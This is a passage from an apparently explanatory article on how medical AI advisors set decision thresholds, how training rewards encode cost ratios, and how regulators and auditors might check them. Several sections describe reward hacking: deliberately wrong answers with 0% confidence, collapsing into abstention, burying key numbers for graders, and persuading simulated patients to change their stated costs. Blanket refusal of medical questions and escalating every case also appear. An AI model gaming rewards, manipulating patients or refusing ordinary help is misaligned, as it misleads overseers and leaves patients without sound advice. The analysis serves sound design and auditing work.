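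Waiting also raises D directly. Suppose someone has a 20% chance of a serious condition, a miss costs 10 and an unnecessary emergency visit costs 1. Going straight to the emergency department has an expected cost of 0.8. A telephone appointment costs 0.3, but if waiting for it does ill people a fraction w of the harm of a miss, the expected total is 0.3 + w × 0.2 × 10. The appointment is better only if w is below a quarter. The advisor may not know w, but it should assume w is high if the condition can become irreversible within hours.

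If no clinician is available, the advisor has nobody to pass the case to. The person will either act or wait, so the advisor should go back to the ordinary threshold, which is 9.1% for a cost ratio of 10. If the nearest hospital is a day's journey away, an unnecessary trip is a greater burden. If that reduces the ratio to 3, the threshold rises to 25%. The higher threshold may change the recommendation, but the advisor should still give one.

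Refusal is hardest to justify here, though it may appeal to a developer because a chatbot that declines every medical question never gives a wrong answer. Some questions are too hard for an advisor, and it may have no risk estimate worth reporting. Even then, it can tell the person which symptoms mean they should call an ambulance.

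## How could each policy be trained?

Under any of the four policies, a developer can train either the advisor's probabilities or its recommendations. The developer can train the probabilities against what later happened to patients and leave the decision to a formula. To train the recommendations, the developer can use reinforcement learning. A program scores advice such as "have the biopsy" or "wait", and training makes advice with a high score, or reward, more likely. An accurate probability is useful whatever the costs are, but a reward for recommendations always implies a cost ratio, even if nobody wrote one down.

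### Cost ratios hidden in rewards

The simplest reward gives 1 point for a correct recommendation and none for a wrong one. This rewards accuracy, so the advisor learns a 50% threshold.

Human ratings also imply a ratio between the costs of the two errors, but it is harder to find. Suppose half the raters deduct 9 points for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit, while the other half deduct 1 point for either error. The average deductions are 5 and 1, so the advisor learns a threshold of 1/6, or 17%. The raters' own thresholds are 10% and 50%, so 17% suits neither group.

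HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, grades answers by adding or deducting points for specific criteria, and some developers use these criteria as a training reward. *OPD Before RL* (2026) gives examples for a person whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for explaining how to relieve the strain and improve posture, and 6 for advising the person to text less and call more. It loses 5 for failing to advise seeking professional help if symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse. Leaving out this warning therefore lowers the score less than leaving out the tip about texting.

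A model in training can't see the grading criteria, so it has to guess when a warning matters. If leaving out a needed warning loses 5 points and adding an unneeded one loses 1, the model should include the warning whenever the chance that it matters is above 1/6. If unneeded warnings lose nothing, the threshold falls to zero and the model should include a warning in every answer.

The mix of training cases matters too. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) sorts 453 of HealthBench's conversations about emergency referral by the majority view of physicians: 139 are emergencies, 134 are not, and 180 are emergencies only under certain conditions. About half of the clear cases are therefore emergencies. Training on such a balanced set has the same effect as the rebalancing described earlier. If 1 in 100 of the model's users has an emergency, a reward that treats both errors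 equally trains the model to act as if missing an emergency were about 100 times as bad as making a needless referral.

The trainer must also choose how to grade the 180 conditional cases. HealthBench accepts an answer that either sets out the relevant conditions or asks for the missing facts. A stricter criterion in the same study accepts only answers that ask, so using it as a reward would favour questions over conditional advice.

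A developer can at least write down the ratio between the penalties for the two kinds of error. *Authority-Preserving Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Assistants* (2026) does this for advice at four levels of urgency. The penalty is 4.6 to 9.0 units for advice one level too low for a high-risk patient, and 0.71 to 3.45 units for advice one level too high. The first error counts as 1.3 to 12.7 times as bad as the second. A short list of criteria also makes the ratio easier to review. *Health-SCORE* (2026), for example, trains health models with 29 general criteria.

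### Training the probability

Calibration training rewards a model for stating how likely it is to be right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared rewards of this kind on small open models. The models answered maths and reading questions and gave a confidence with each answer. The table shows the accuracy of one model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), on reading questions from which the researchers had removed some of the source passages:

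| Reward | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a correct answer | 63% | 21% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answer plus Brier score | 63% | 20% |
| Correct answer plus twice the Brier score | 53% | 10% |
| Correct answer plus log score | 20% | 2% |

With the Brier score alone, the model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating 0% confidence. Adding a point for correct answers removes this incentive only if the point is large enough. Let p be the chance that an honest attempt is right, and let k be the weight on the Brier score. An honest attempt with confidence p earns on average

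p − k × p × (1 − p)

With k = 1 this is p², which is never below the 0 that a deliberate wrong answer earns. With k = 2 it is negative whenever p is below 50%. At p = 30%, an honest attempt earns −0.12, so the model earns more by failing on purpose. That fits the results, in which accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions. The same reward with k = 2 did almost no damage on one set of maths problems but pushed accuracy to nearly zero on another.

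This risk depends on what the advisor has to predict. Whether a man has prostate cancer doesn't depend on the advisor's answer, so the Brier score alone is a safe reward for estimating that probability. But if the model is asked what is wrong with him and how sure it is, it could get a perfect score by naming a disease he clearly doesn't have and stating 0% confidence.

Calibration can carry over to new subjects. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths, using a reward like the third one in the table. On factual questions, its calibration error was then similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it answered far fewer of them correctly. A medical developer would still need to check calibration on patients.

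### A reward that includes the costs

To train recommendations directly without fixing one ratio, a developer can vary the costs and show them to the model. For each training case, draw a number c between 0 and 1 and put it in the prompt. Charge the model c for a false positive, 1 − c for a false negative and nothing for a correct recommendation. If the person has the disease with probability p:

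- Acting costs (1 − p) × c on average.
- Waiting costs p × (1 − c) on average.
- Waiting therefore costs more than acting by p × (1 − c) − (1 − p) × c = p − c.

The best policy acts exactly when p is greater than c. So c is the decision threshold, and the cost ratio is (1 − c)/c.

Consider the man with an 8% risk. If c is 0.05, the father's threshold, the expected loss is 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.046 for the biopsy and 0.08 × 0.95 = 0.076 for waiting, so the better advice is the biopsy. If c is 0.20, the expected loss is 0.184 for the biopsy and 0.064 for waiting, so the better advice is to wait.

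The policy is trained on outcomes, and a single outcome can favor the wrong advice. If this man turns out to be healthy, the correct advice at c = 0.05 costs 0.05 and the wrong advice costs nothing. It takes many patients to show which advice is better, especially when p is close to c. With a risk of 3% and a c of 0.02, it takes about 1,200 patients for the average difference in cost between the two kinds of advice to reach twice its standard error. The developer can reuse each patient's data with many values of c, but needs to know the outcome for everyone, including people the advisor would have told to wait.

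The model may also ignore c. If it does, and c is spread evenly between 0 and 1, each type of error carries an average penalty of 0.5, so the model learns a 50% threshold, as it would if rewarded for accuracy. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found something similar in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They trained one model on maths with penalties for wrong answers that varied from 0 to 10. The prompt stated the penalty, and the model could abstain. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across models that each trained on a single penalty. It behaved much like a model trained only on the average penalty, 3.6.

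#### What researchers have tried

The version with two medical errors is a proposal. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest successful test, in which the choice was between answering a question and abstaining. The prompt stated a confidence target. A right answer earned one minus the target, a wrong answer lost the target, and abstaining scored 0. If we replace "answer" with "act" and "right" with "ill", the difference in reward between acting and not acting is the same as with c.

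He et al. traced an earlier failure by Wu et al. partly to GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, then adjusts each response's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one is wrong. The wrong answer's adjusted reward is −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, so the size of the penalty has no effect. He et al. removed the division.

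Even with that, the model trained on the reward described above barely distinguished between targets. An older form of the reward, in which a right answer always earns 1 and the penalty for a wrong one grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, taught the model the difference early but made training unstable. Training therefore started with the older form and moved gradually to the bounded one. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still about 9 points below the highest target.

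A medical developer might have to adapt this schedule, because most medical thresholds are low. At c = 0.05, training could start with a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 19 for a miss, then gradually shrink them to 0.05 and 0.95. The ratio stays the same, but the early differences in reward are 20 times larger than the final ones.

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues trained models on worked examples instead of using a reward. Each example paired the model's own earlier probability with the action that the stated costs implied. After training on written calculations, three of the six small models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases that used familiar wording. Models trained to answer without a calculation still made mistakes in 16% to 43% of cases when the costs were stated in a form not used in training, such as bets. This training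 makes decisions consistent with the model's probability but doesn't make the probability more accurate.

One study favours keeping the two steps separate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested reinforcement learning, with the same bounded reward, to train a model to decide when to answer. It also tested leaving the model unchanged and training a separate checker to estimate whether each answer was right. Reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results from run to run. The checker let through 31% of answers, of which 14.5% were wrong, while a simpler filter on the original model's confidence let through 20%, of which 23% were wrong. On a second set of questions, though, the checker did worse than never answering.

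Direct training is therefore most useful for open conversations, where code can't apply the threshold.

### Training an advisor to use guidelines

One proposal is to reward the model for finding the right guideline and threshold, and to give it further points for checking that the threshold applies to this action, risk score and person. If the grader checks only that the guideline exists and the number is correct, the model can earn full marks by citing NICE's 3% rule for cancer referrals to support a prostate biopsy.

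To prevent this, the developer can train on pairs of cases that differ in one fact. A 75-year-old is within the age range of the American statin guideline and an 85-year-old isn't, so the model should apply the threshold only to the first. Yamin and colleagues used a similar technique to train models to notice missing costs. They replaced the sentence that gave a cost with an irrelevant one of the same length. Models that answered directly then had to identify which costs, if any, were missing. They were right in 11% to 43% of cases before training and in 85% to 99.7% afterwards.

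The training set should also include many questions for which no guideline gives a threshold. Otherwise the model learns that there is always a guideline to cite.

### Training an advisor to ask

A simulated patient can have a cost ratio that the advisor doesn't see. The training loop could work like this:

1. Draw a threshold t for the patient, for example between 5% and 20%, and draw whether he has cancer from his estimated risk.
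2. Let the advisor ask about his values or give a recommendation straight away. The simulator answers questions using t.
3. Charge t for an unnecessary biopsy or 1 − t for a missed cancer, plus a fixed price for each question.

The penalty for asking a question determines when the advisor asks. By the formula in the section on asking, if the penalty is 0.005, or 1/25 of the average man's loss from an unnecessary biopsy, a question is worthwhile when the risk is between about 9% and 16%. With no penalty, the advisor has no reason not to ask everyone. With a penalty above 0.019, it should never ask. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) penalizes one question as much as one wrong guess about the user's preferences, and also tests other penalties.

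If the reward used the costs the patient states at the end of the conversation, the advisor could also improve its score by influencing what he says. Persuading a man with an 8% risk that his threshold is 1% instead of 8% would cut the expected cost of a biopsy from 0.074 to 0.009 without changing his health. The developer should therefore fix each simulated patient's costs before the conversation and score the advice using those. Some simulated patients should also be suggestible, so that leading questions produce misleading answers and worse advice.

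A single score at the end doesn't show which questions helped. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) notes that this is a problem even with unlimited simulated users. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) avoids it for web assistants by giving each simulated user 27 attributes with known effects on the outcome. The researchers can then calculate whether each question was worth asking, but the paper acknowledges that this control makes the users less realistic.

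#### Simulated users who don't resemble patients

Simulated users usually have definite preferences. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), the simulator looks up each answer in a written profile and replies "No Preference" if the profile doesn't contain one. Real patients are often less sure and less consistent than these simulated users.

An advisor trained on accurate simulated answers can learn to ask too often, because real patients' answers are sometimes inaccurate. At a risk of 8%, for example, asking helps only if more than three quarters of the answers are accurate. A developer could set the simulator's error rate by asking real patients the same question in two ways and measuring how often their answers conflict. The simulator should also include people who misunderstand the numbers, refuse to answer or change their minds after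 hearing what a biopsy involves. The developer should still test the trained advisor with patients before relying on it.

### Training an advisor to show the switching point

The switching point is easy to grade because a program can calculate it from the risk. Training can also reward consistent answers when the same costs are stated in different ways, for instance as "I would accept 19 unnecessary biopsies" and "I would act at 5%". Yamin and colleagues trained on restated costs, but rewarding the switching point itself is a proposal.

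A model can easily be consistent without estimating risk accurately. For example, a model that gives everyone a 50% risk always has a switching point of 1. The developer must therefore score the probabilities separately against outcomes.

The model could also put the correct number in the ninth paragraph, where a grading program would find it but a patient would miss it. A better reward would depend on what a reader does with the advice. The developer can show the first hundred words of the answer to two simulated readers, one who would accept 19 unnecessary biopsies and one who would accept 4. The model earns the reward only if the first reader chooses the biopsy and the second waits. The simulated readers are language models, which may read more thoroughly than people, so the developer should repeat some of these tests with real readers.

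### Training an advisor to abstain

Researchers have tested this policy more than the others, mostly on maths and factual questions. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on multiple-choice medical questions, with a separate version for each penalty:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Questions answered | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 54% | 59% |
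| 2 | 21% | 76% |
| 5 | 7% | 87% |
| 10 | Under 1% | – |

A penalty of 10 requires 91% confidence, which is higher than any version's accuracy. Refusing almost everything may therefore have been the right response for such a weak model.

Training can also make a model stop answering questions it could get right. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. If most answers lose points early in training, the model answers less often overall, including on questions it would get right. Once it almost never answers, it rarely earns the points that would correct this, and the part of training that normally keeps a model close to its original behaviour weakens too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress. In the paper's tests, it took no more than ten training steps for models to stop answering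 questions they could still solve.

One solution is to make the model always give an answer and a confidence level, reward both, and let software decide afterwards whether to show the answer. This increased the number of questions answered and improved accuracy and calibration.

These experiments assign no cost to abstaining, but in medicine abstaining has one. The developer should state that cost in the prompt and vary it along with the other two. In the previous section, a miss had a cost of 10 and passing a patient to a clinician had a cost of 0.5. With those values, passing on everyone with a 1% risk has a cost of 0.5 per person, while telling them to wait has an expected cost of 0.1. The simulation should also include referred patients who never reach the clinician, and count the full cost of a miss if they are ill.

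If abstaining means sending people to the emergency department and the reward counts only missed emergencies, an advisor can get a perfect score by always abstaining. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) shows that a program that escalates every case has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. The reward must therefore also penalize unnecessary visits, which again means choosing a cost ratio.

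## How could each policy be audited?

An outside body, such as a regulator or a hospital choosing a product, can audit an advisor without access to its training data or internals. Yamin and colleagues have published the code for their triage reanalysis, along with every model's probabilities and decisions. An audit could build on their method like this:

1. Choose one action and one group of users, such as "go to the emergency department now" for adults who message a hospital.
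2. Write cases whose risks straddle the plausible thresholds. A patient with a 95% risk reveals almost nothing, because any reasonable advisor would send that patient to hospital.
3. Ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, several times each. Record the model version and the reasoning level.
4. Estimate the default threshold, with an interval that shows how precise the estimate is.
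5. State several cost ratios, and check that the threshold moves in the right direction and far enough. Yamin and colleagues used 1:100, 1:10, 1:5, 1:1, 5:1, 10:1 and 100:1, in everyday language.
6. Repeat the test with changes that shouldn't affect the threshold, such as new wording or a different patient's sex.
7. Compare the stated probabilities with real outcomes or expert judgments.

Step 5 matters even if the default looks good. Yamin and colleagues point out that a model nobody can control may look acceptable because its default happens to match the evaluator's own preference. They add that a model may look unsafe because its default differs from that preference, even if it follows instructions well.

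The auditor should set the pass marks before seeing any results, and keep some cases secret so that developers can't train on them.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor tests a chatbot on 100 different cases, 20 at each of five stated probabilities, without mentioning costs.

| Stated probability of an emergency | Cases sent to the emergency department |
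|---|---|
| 2% | 0 of 20 |
| 5% | 2 of 20 |
| 10% | 8 of 20 |
| 20% | 17 of 20 |
| 40% | 20 of 20 |

The share of patients referred rises from 40% at a stated probability of 10% to 85% at 20%. Linear interpolation puts the threshold, where the share reaches 50%, at 10% + 10% × (50 − 40)/(85 − 40), or 12.2%. This implies a cost ratio of 0.878/0.122, or about 7. Fitting a logistic curve to all five rows gives a threshold of about 13%. The rule "refer above 12.2%" reproduces 87 of the 100 decisions.

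The auditor can use the bootstrap to get an interval, as Yamin and colleagues did. In each round, a program draws 20 cases at random from each row, allowing repeats, and recalculates the threshold. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the results run from about 9% to 15%, which means a cost ratio of about 6 to 10. The top and bottom rows contribute almost nothing, so the auditor should add cases between 5% and 20% to narrow the interval.

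If the cases include variants of the same vignette, as in the triage reanalysis, the program should draw whole vignettes. Otherwise the interval will be too narrow.

Next, the auditor states three cost ratios and recovers the threshold again each time:

| Stated ratio | Correct threshold | Recovered threshold | Recovered ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 14% | 6 |
| 19 | 5% | 9% | 10 |

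The threshold moves in the right direction but not far enough. When the stated ratio rises 19-fold, the recovered ratio rises only about 3.4-fold, which is 41% of the distance on a logarithmic scale. A woman who thinks a missed emergency is 19 times as bad as a wasted trip, and whose risk of an emergency is 7%, would wrongly be told to stay at home.

A policy could reasonably pass if the correct threshold falls inside the recovered interval at every cost ratio users are likely to have. The auditor also needs to limit the interval's width, because a test with very few cases would produce a wide interval and be easy to pass.

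These thresholds are on the chatbot's own probability scale, so the auditor still needs step 7 to find the cost ratio that patients actually face.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

Some answers change even when the prompt doesn't, so the auditor needs a baseline. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) measured one for three models on ethical dilemmas in medicine. Rerunning the same cases changed 3% of the decisions. Rewording the sentences about values changed fewer than 9%, even when every word was different, while reversing the values in those sentences changed 23%. An auditor can likewise report how often an advisor's decisions change when the prompt is repeated, when it is paraphrased, and when the patient's preferences in it are changed.

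An auditor should still test paraphrases of the cost ratio, because rewording it made the larger models that Liu and colleagues tested fail the mirror test. They recommend that evaluations also report the default operating point. With no costs stated, their four models caught 88% to 98% of the women who developed diabetes but also flagged 51% to 72% of those who didn't.

The answer format can change the miss rate, so the auditor should also let the advisor reply in its own words. A second language model can sort the replies into "go", "wait" and "depends", since forcing conditional advice into "go" or "wait" would distort the threshold. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) suggests having several models sort the same replies and having people check a sample. Chandak and colleagues compared 50 of their sorting model's labels with a human reviewer's,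 and all 50 matched.

To test follow-up turns, the auditor needs to simulate a patient and fix the patient's facts in advance. Sometimes the patient should answer "I don't know" or leave after the advisor's first reply. If that reply ends with a question and the patient never returns, the auditor should record what the patient would have done based on that reply alone.

When auditors vary a patient's age or sex, they can interpret the results more easily if they get the chatbot's probabilities and decisions from separate conversations. Age and sex can legitimately change the probability of a heart attack, but they don't by themselves make a missed heart attack less serious. If the threshold inferred from the chatbot's decisions is 12% for men and 18% for women, the chatbot is acting as if a miss were about 7 times as bad as a false alarm for men and 4.6 times as bad for women, even if its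 probabilities are equally accurate for both.

### Tests for each policy

The steps so far apply to any advisor. Each policy also needs its own test, and the ones here are proposals, not established methods.

An advisor that uses guidelines should cite one that exists, is current, and covers this action, risk score and person. The auditor can test this with cases where an outdated or mismatched guideline would give the wrong answer. For example, suppose the 2026 statin guideline covers an American adult whose ten-year risk on PREVENT is 6%. That risk is above the guideline's 5% threshold, so an advisor that says it is below the threshold has probably applied the old 7.5% one. The auditor should also include cases where no threshold applies, to check whether the advisor says so.

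If the policy is to ask, the auditor should first count how often the advisor asks about values, not symptoms, at different risks. For a prostate biopsy, with thresholds between 5% and 20%, it should ask much more often at a risk of 12% than at 2% or 30%. Then the auditor should copy the conversation up to the man's reply and change only the reply. "I would accept 19 unnecessary biopsies" and "I would accept 4" should lead to opposite advice at a risk of 8%, but to the same advice at 2% or 30%. The auditor should ignore whether the advisor thanks him for sharing his preferences, because every model Basu tested acknowledged the patient's values while its advice changed little.

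For conditional advice, the auditor can calculate the switching point from the stated risk and compare it with the one the advisor gives. At a risk of 8%, the correct answer is 11.5 unnecessary biopsies, and an answer of 12.5 suggests that the advisor also counted the biopsy that finds the cancer. The auditor should check the risk itself separately, as described in step 7. The auditor should also show the advice to real people, tell each of them how many unnecessary biopsies to imagine accepting, and see whether they choose the matching option.

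An advisor that abstains should declare the range of risks in which it does so. If that range is 5% to 50%, the auditor needs to know both the share of abstentions that fall inside it and the share of cases inside it on which the advisor abstains. An advisor can easily score well on the first measure alone, because abstaining only once, at a risk of 10%, would give it 100%.

The auditor also has to find out what people do after the advisor abstains. In the earlier example with a 20% risk, a handover was worthwhile only if more than 80% of patients saw the clinician. By WHO's formula, measuring a rate of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 246 people. A hospital could get the rate from its appointment records, but the maker of a general chatbot would have to contact users.

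### Values that a cost ratio leaves out

An advisor could weigh misses and false alarms exactly as a patient wants and still press treatment on people who have refused it. Chandak and colleagues built VALUEPRISM to test how models handle these wider conflicts. It measures how much weight a model gives to four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly).

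VALUEPRISM has 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations that favour different principles. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed. Twelve models answered each case ten times in the role of an experienced physician, and 25 American physicians answered each case once.

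In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians' votes. But a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and the models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. The models' written explanations covered both sides, mentioning 86% of the relevant principles on average. A patient reading one would see a balanced discussion and couldn't tell that the recommendation rarely changes when the model is asked again.

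To estimate the weights, Chandak and colleagues scored each option +1 for a principle it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 otherwise. They then fitted a logistic curve to the differences between the two options' scores, much as the triage researchers fitted one to probabilities. Eight models were no further from the physicians' combined profile than 95% of individual physicians were. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, while the physicians' combined profile gave it 44%.

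These weights are less reliable than the finding about consistency. When other physicians rescored the options, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the scores, and the new scores changed the top principle for half the models. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians was more stable. The panel was a small group of volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres. Because the cases leave little room to defer or gather information, VALUEPRISM can't test an advisor whose policy is to ask or abstain.

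Any comparison with doctors also depends on which doctors are chosen. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked three models which of two patients a doctor should see first, and compared their answers with his own. Agreement was low, at 0.17 to 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. He also found that a small change in the target preferences, such as giving priority to patients with eye pain, greatly changed how the models ranked against each other.

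### One default for everyone

A model that imitated doctors' disagreement by varying its answers at random would not give better advice. Suppose again that men's thresholds for a biopsy are spread evenly from 5% to 20%. At a risk of 8%, the fifth of men with thresholds below 8% should have the biopsy. An advisor that tells every man to wait is right for the other 80%. If a fifth of doctors recommend the biopsy and each man sees a doctor at random, the advice is right for only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the men.

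Under a single default, the same fifth of men always get the wrong advice, and asking again doesn't help. If a man in that group consults three doctors instead, he has a 49% chance of hearing at least one recommend the biopsy (1 − 0.8³). He can also learn from their disagreement that the choice may depend on his values. Chandak and colleagues note that patients can choose another doctor or get a second opinion, and that patient-facing models have no equivalent safeguard.

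This risk, called a deployment monoculture, arises because a patient usually consults only one model, even though the 12 models' profiles differed from one another about as much as the physicians' did. A hospital could show each patient the advice of several models, but somebody would have to choose the models and decide what to do when they disagree, and both are value judgments.

An error in a chatbot's threshold can also affect many people at once. If an update moves the threshold from 5% to 12%, every user whose risk is between those figures gets different advice. The developer can reverse the change just as quickly, which nobody could do with thousands of doctors, but only if someone repeats the audit and notices the change.

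### Labels for a model's values

*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, a 2026 paper in the journal NEJM AI, proposes that clinical AI should carry "Values In the Model" labels. Isaac Kohane led the work, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*

*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a summary of the proposal, gives the example of a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends an MRI, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting. Doctors could defend either recommendation, and the man can't see the incentive behind it. A label would disclose whether the developer had built in such a viewpoint. It would also report how the system behaves on a library of test cases, such as whether it tends to recommend intervention and whether its choices are closer to those of patients,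 clinicians or insurers. The proposal includes logging what systems do in real use and refreshing the library as its cases leak into training data.

Basu collected pilot data for such labels. With no preferences stated, recommendations averaged 3.5 for GPT-5.2, 3.0 for DeepSeek-R1, and 2.0 for both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). GPT-5.2 scored 4 on the heart case and 3 on the cancer case, so Basu argues that each specialty needs its own label. Separate labels are sensible, but with only one case per specialty, the gap could come from differences between the two patients.

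A label that gives the audit's results would be more useful than one like "conservative", which is too vague to help someone decide whether to follow the advice. For the invented chatbot, the label could read: "Sends adults to the emergency department at a risk of about 12% (9% to 15%), which treats a missed emergency as about 7 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Adjusts less than halfway to a preference you state." It should also give the model version and the test date.

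The label needs to give the reason for the threshold as well as the number. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, patients discussed a tool that recommended a mental health referral if the risk of postpartum depression was above 30%. They struggled to understand what the risks meant in practice and why the threshold was there, and one asked, "what about those people in the middle?"

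### What the rules require

In the United States, the main document is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance on which software for clinicians falls outside regulation as a medical device. It replaced a 2022 version that critics thought imposed unnecessary conditions, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports. To stay outside regulation, software must let a clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

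- the intended use, users and patients
- the medical information the software needs
- how they developed and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing data.

Under the guidance, clinicians should be able to identify any clinical guideline the software relies on, for instance by its date or version. The guidance's recommendations, which aren't binding, don't call for disclosing the decision threshold, the cost ratio or a justification for either. A developer could still describe the threshold as part of the algorithm's logic.

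The 2026 version is also less strict about risk estimates. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* reports that the FDA deleted a statement that software giving a patient's risk score fails one of the conditions for staying outside regulation. The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce device rules on software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, if that is the only clinically appropriate option and the software meets the other conditions. But whether only one option is appropriate can depend on the threshold. For the man with an 8% risk, a developer who assumes a cost ratio of 19 might consider a biopsy the only appropriate choice.

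Software that gives recommendations to patients counts as a device, and so does software for time-critical decisions, such as a sepsis alarm. The guidance leaves the requirements for those products to other rules, and under some existing policies the FDA chooses not to enforce those requirements. So the guidance's disclosure list doesn't apply to a chatbot that advises patients directly, even though patients are less able than clinicians to work out a hidden threshold.

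The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring providers to document the threshold. It classes systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, and providers of high-risk systems must document their main design choices, the reasons for them and what the system is designed to optimise. A decision threshold arguably belongs in that documentation, but the Act doesn't name it or require a cost ratio, and the documentation is for authorities, not patients. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

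Only the standards for research papers explicitly call for reporting the threshold. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a study of a prediction model should report. One is an explanation of any classification and how the researchers identified its thresholds. The glossary gives decision curve analysis as an example of how to measure clinical usefulness. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* paraphrases TRIPOD-LLM, a companion checklist for language models, as calling for researchers to describe and justify thresholds "where applicable".

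Many journals now require such checklists. But a researcher could satisfy the item on thresholds by writing "we maximised Youden's index", without mentioning the cost ratio this implies. The checklists also apply only to published studies, so they don't oblige a company to report anything when it updates a chatbot. Until the law changes, a hospital could use its purchase contract to ask for the default threshold for each action, the reason for it, and a new audit after every update.
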